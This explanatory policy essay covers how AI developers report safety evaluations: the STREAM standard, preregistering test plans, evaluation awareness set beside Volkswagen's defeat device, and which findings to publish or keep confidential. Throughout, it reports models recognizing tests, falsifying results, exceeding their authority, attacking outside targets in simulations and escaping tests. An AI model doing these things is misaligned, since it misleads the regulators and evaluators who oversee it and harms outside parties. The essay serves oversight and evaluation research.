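The most detailed standard for reporting AI evaluations is STREAM, which covers tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). For full credit, a developer must give the number of test runs, a measure of statistical uncertainty, the limits on computing resources, and a detailed account of how it drew out the model's abilities. It must also say roughly how long its safety team had to consider the results before release.

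STREAM uses an invented example to show why the details of testing matter. A model averages 47.3% under standard conditions. It scores 52.6% with extra software to help it work through the tasks, and 63.7% when it also gets a larger computing budget and the testers keep the best of five answers. A developer that published only one of these scores could mislead readers even if the score was accurate.

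*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which all three authors had helped write. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, but no report came close on any single test. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 on any test.

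None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. For example, none included a sample test question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. These reports were among the most detailed of their time. They came out before STREAM, so they don't show how developers have reported since.

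Reed and colleagues also found a case where a test's format hid a model's progress. OpenAI gave o3 a multiple-choice virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version that required models to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A regulator who compared only the two scores of 59% would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when OpenAI released its report, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

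The gaps extend beyond biology. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined more than 100,000 published results, mostly from public databases of test scores. About 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, and 98.2% of model-test pairs had results from only one party. When several organizations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Some developers may have published the missing details where the researchers did not search, but a regulator would have trouble finding them there too.

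Outsiders can't fill all these gaps. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored about twice as high as companies whose reports the researchers compiled, mainly because the self-prepared reports included information that was not public. More open companies may also have been more willing to take part, so the difference doesn't show how much the others would reveal if a law required it.

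### Filing the plan before the results

Trial registration let outsiders catch outcome switching because researchers had named their main outcome before seeing the data. For registration to work for AI, developers would also have to name their main measures before seeing results, and someone would have to compare the plan with the report. That comparison may be easier than it was for drugs. The medical registry holds hundreds of thousands of studies, while frontier developers release so few models that a small team could check every report.

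Ensuring that the plan comes before the results is harder. A drug company usually runs a large trial once, but an AI developer tests many versions of a model during training. By the time it files a plan for the final version, it may already know roughly how that version will score. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a partial solution, a template that requires researchers to disclose earlier trial runs, including how many versions of a prompt they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their predictions.

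An outside evaluator can commit to a test plan before a model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its data, 11 test configurations and exclusion rules on March 25, 2026, then tested six models that companies released afterward. The study concerned the use of language models in research, not their dangers, but a government tester could use the same method.

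However, copying the rules for drug trials too closely would cause a problem. Researchers who try many outcomes and report the best one tend to exaggerate a drug's benefits, but testers who try many prompts to find out whether a model can help build a weapon get a better estimate of the danger. Testers are instead tempted to stop looking too early, so a plan should set a minimum amount of effort and let them go beyond it, as long as they report what they added.

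The plan should also state what evidence would change the developer's conclusion. To get full credit under STREAM, a developer must report this and say whether it was registered in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a model that moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions, such as raising novices' performance by 30 percentage points. That rule leaves much less room for interpretation than OpenAI's phrase "reliably evade detection."

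Reed and colleagues suggest a softer version, in which developers publish which results would indicate a higher risk but remain free to revise their interpretation. This is sensible while the science is young, since a model could cross a poorly chosen threshold without being dangerous. But a developer could also use that freedom to explain away any inconvenient result. The developer should at least have to publish the original threshold beside the new one and explain the change.

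Advance plans have drawbacks. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for a registration mandate in AI research, acknowledges that registering can make projects longer and more stressful. The delay would matter more to developers hurrying to release a model than to most researchers. Publishing a full plan could also expose the test questions, which might then end up in a model's training data. A developer could avoid this by filing the questions confidentially and publishing only the thresholds and the filing date.

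### When the model recognizes the test

Volkswagen's cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognized the tests. Many AI models can also recognize tests, which makes good results hard to interpret.

Researchers measure how well a model can tell tests from real use by showing it records of both and asking which are which. On the usual scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best scores in a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acted as an agent. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used a newer set of records and reported scores from 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models. Each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models.

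The two studies used different records and questions, so their scores don't show whether the ability rose or fell between them. Li and colleagues found that the choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. Even the ranking of models could change depending on which AI systems' conversations served as examples of real use. A developer that reports an awareness score should therefore explain how it measured awareness.

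A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so evaluators also look for signs of test awareness in a model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic reported a rise in these signs from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo found them in 41.1% of Astra's runs, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%.

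Written reasoning probably understates how often models recognize tests, because a model can recognize one without writing that down. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could tell test prompts from ordinary prompts by the internal activity of each of the six models studied. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of such findings, Anthropic used a similar method and found signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioral tests.

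Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not "substantial evidence" about its alignment, because of its awareness of being evaluated and because testing lasted only three days. Those rates include 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, which might otherwise look very reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. Both responses are more useful to a regulator than a clean score without a warning.

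Researchers disagree about how much models' awareness of being tested changes their behavior. Some have found that models refuse more harmful requests when they reason about being tested, while Knecht and colleagues found little effect. Others have altered models' internal activity to suppress this awareness and seen behavior change. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) finds that some artificial neurons are involved in both awareness and refusal, so altering them might affect refusals directly. Regulators therefore can't apply a standard correction for awareness to a model's score.

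### How far the Volkswagen comparison goes

The comparison holds in one important respect, since a regulator who repeats a test will get the same misleading result if the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. A different test may reveal more. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built one to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and that Astra never did. But in AISI's simulation of similar incidents, Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the rules didn't mention the internet.

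The two tests differed too much to compare their percentages directly. Still, someone who had seen only OpenAI's result of zero would have been too confident. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, told readers to be wary of such sharp improvements. According to Transformer, he thought they suggested "whack-a-mole," with OpenAI suppressing specific behaviors without fixing the underlying cause.

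A gap between test results and real behavior is much weaker evidence of fraud in AI than it was in Volkswagen's case. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that recognized the test, and the company could have disclosed it. An AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone at the developer intending it, and the developer may not know how this affects the results.

Awareness of a test can also make the results look either better or worse. Volkswagen's cars polluted less during the test, but a model might behave worse if it thinks nobody real will be hurt. AISI noted that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that they were, its attacks would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But accepting this excuse is risky, because other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated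 before attacking them.

The West Virginia researchers could measure a Volkswagen's exhaust by driving it on ordinary roads, but nobody can responsibly give a model the chance to attack real companies to see what happens. OpenAI's closest substitute is to replay real tasks from its employees' work in a simulation. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and less than 1% in the original work.

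After excluding runs in which either model showed awareness of being tested, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. This is better evidence of improvement than results from an obviously artificial test. But it can't rule out awareness that the models didn't express, and OpenAI chose the tasks and built the system that judged the runs. An outside evaluator could strengthen the evidence by repeating the exercise with its own tasks and judge.

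### Who should see the reports, and what candor should earn

Outsiders can find mistakes in a published report, but a company may be more willing to admit mistakes confidentially. AI developers have told METR privately about incidents, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers share more evidence, including analyses of internal incidents. This supports keeping some information confidential, but private reports to a research group don't give the public or a regulator a complete record.

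Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies make reports anonymous or combine them, so that the government learns about problems without punishing the companies that look for them. This would protect AI companies less than companies in an industry with hundreds of firms. Only a few developers could have produced a report about hundreds of agents escaping a test, and journalists would soon guess which one it was.

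A better way to divide the information is by whether publishing it would help an attacker or spoil a test:

| Part of the report | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Definitions, and counts by severity | Full logs of serious failures |
| Amount of testing | Attempts, computing limits and staff time | Prompts and tools that an attacker could reuse |
| Advance plan | Thresholds, filing date and any later changes | Unpublished test questions |
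| Evaluation awareness | Rates, and how the developer measured them | Transcripts with sensitive content |
| Outside checks | Testers' time, access, conclusions and disagreements | Details of weaknesses that the developer has not fixed |

Details about biological weapons clearly belong in the last column. STREAM lets developers withhold such details if they show them to an independent reviewer, such as a government institute, and publish the reviewer's statement. This gives readers some assurance that the missing evidence exists, though they have to trust the reviewer's judgment.

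Reporting rules can also discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only when it does a risk assessment, it has a reason to skip it or do a less thorough one. SB 53's confidential summaries have this weakness. The remedy is to require a minimum set of assessments, much as every carmaker must run the same standard emissions tests.

Leniency for companies that report promptly is worth copying, but California has few ways to offer it. The DMV can now choose between a restriction and a suspension, but SB 53 provides only for fines. The state could reduce the fine for a developer that reports a problem before anyone else does, and increase it for a false report. But fines of at most $1 million are small for these companies, so reducing them would add little incentive to report. A power to limit who may use a new model would give the state a stronger option.

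Leniency for prompt reporting should reduce the regulatory penalty, not liability for the harm. If a developer promptly reports that its model broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital should still be able to claim its losses. Leniency also encourages reporting only if developers expect to be penalized otherwise. The FDA has never fined a sponsor for missing trial results, so a promise to waive its fines would give sponsors very little reason to report.

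### Where AI differs from cars and drugs

Because there are few releases, the reports are easier to check, but it is harder to learn whether good test results predict safe use. Kaplan and Irvin could compare 55 large trials from before and after 2000. A regulator that sees a few models a year from each developer would need a long time to collect enough cases, and the models would have changed greatly by then. The regulator can still learn a lot about each model, because a single evaluation may include thousands of runs.

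AI tests also change more quickly than emissions tests, which used the same basic cycle for decades. Two recent models scored nearly 100% on AISI's existing hacking tests, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because of similarly high scores, and it warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different system cards. Developers can keep some continuity by running the previous model on each new test, as OpenAI did with Sol.

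Emissions regulators measure grams of pollutants, and drug regulators can count deaths and heart attacks, but there is no agreed measure of harm from AI. Most evaluations measure abilities that could contribute to harm, such as answering virology questions, and experts disagree about how much each ability matters. Another AI model often does the grading, so its mistakes can affect the result.

Testing can harm outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. In this respect, AI testing is more like testing self-driving cars than testing drugs or emissions, since a car on a test drive can hit someone who never agreed to take part. A report due on release day comes too late for such harm. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports that cover unreleased models, and note METR's argument that these would also reduce the pressure to rush assessments just before a launch.

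### Would standard measures repeat the disengagement mistake?

California chose a measure for self-driving cars before anyone knew whether it tracked safety, and took about a decade to drop it. AI evaluations are less mature than road tests were, and developers can train models to do well on a particular test. If a law had required the easier virology format, o3 and o1 would have looked equally capable. Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, but also that waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm.

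A law can standardize how developers describe their tests without choosing the tests or setting a passing score. STREAM does this, and McCaslin and colleagues state that it assesses the quality of reporting, not of the tests themselves. The disengagement reports used a poor measure and also lacked context. If they had included mileage by road type and each company's rules for counting takeovers, readers could have seen much sooner that the totals were not comparable.

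This argument is convincing for definitions and denominators. A developer should be able to say what it counted and how many times it ran a test, whether or not the test later proves useful. The objection is stronger against common risk thresholds, which would give every developer the same number to aim for. For now, legislators could let developers set their own thresholds and require them to file those thresholds before testing.

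Companies can still treat completing a reporting checklist as the goal. A developer could fill in every field for a weak test, and journalists could rank companies by how many fields they filled in. Regulators can limit this problem by giving each required field an expiry date and renewing the field only if someone can show that it helped a reader interpret a result.
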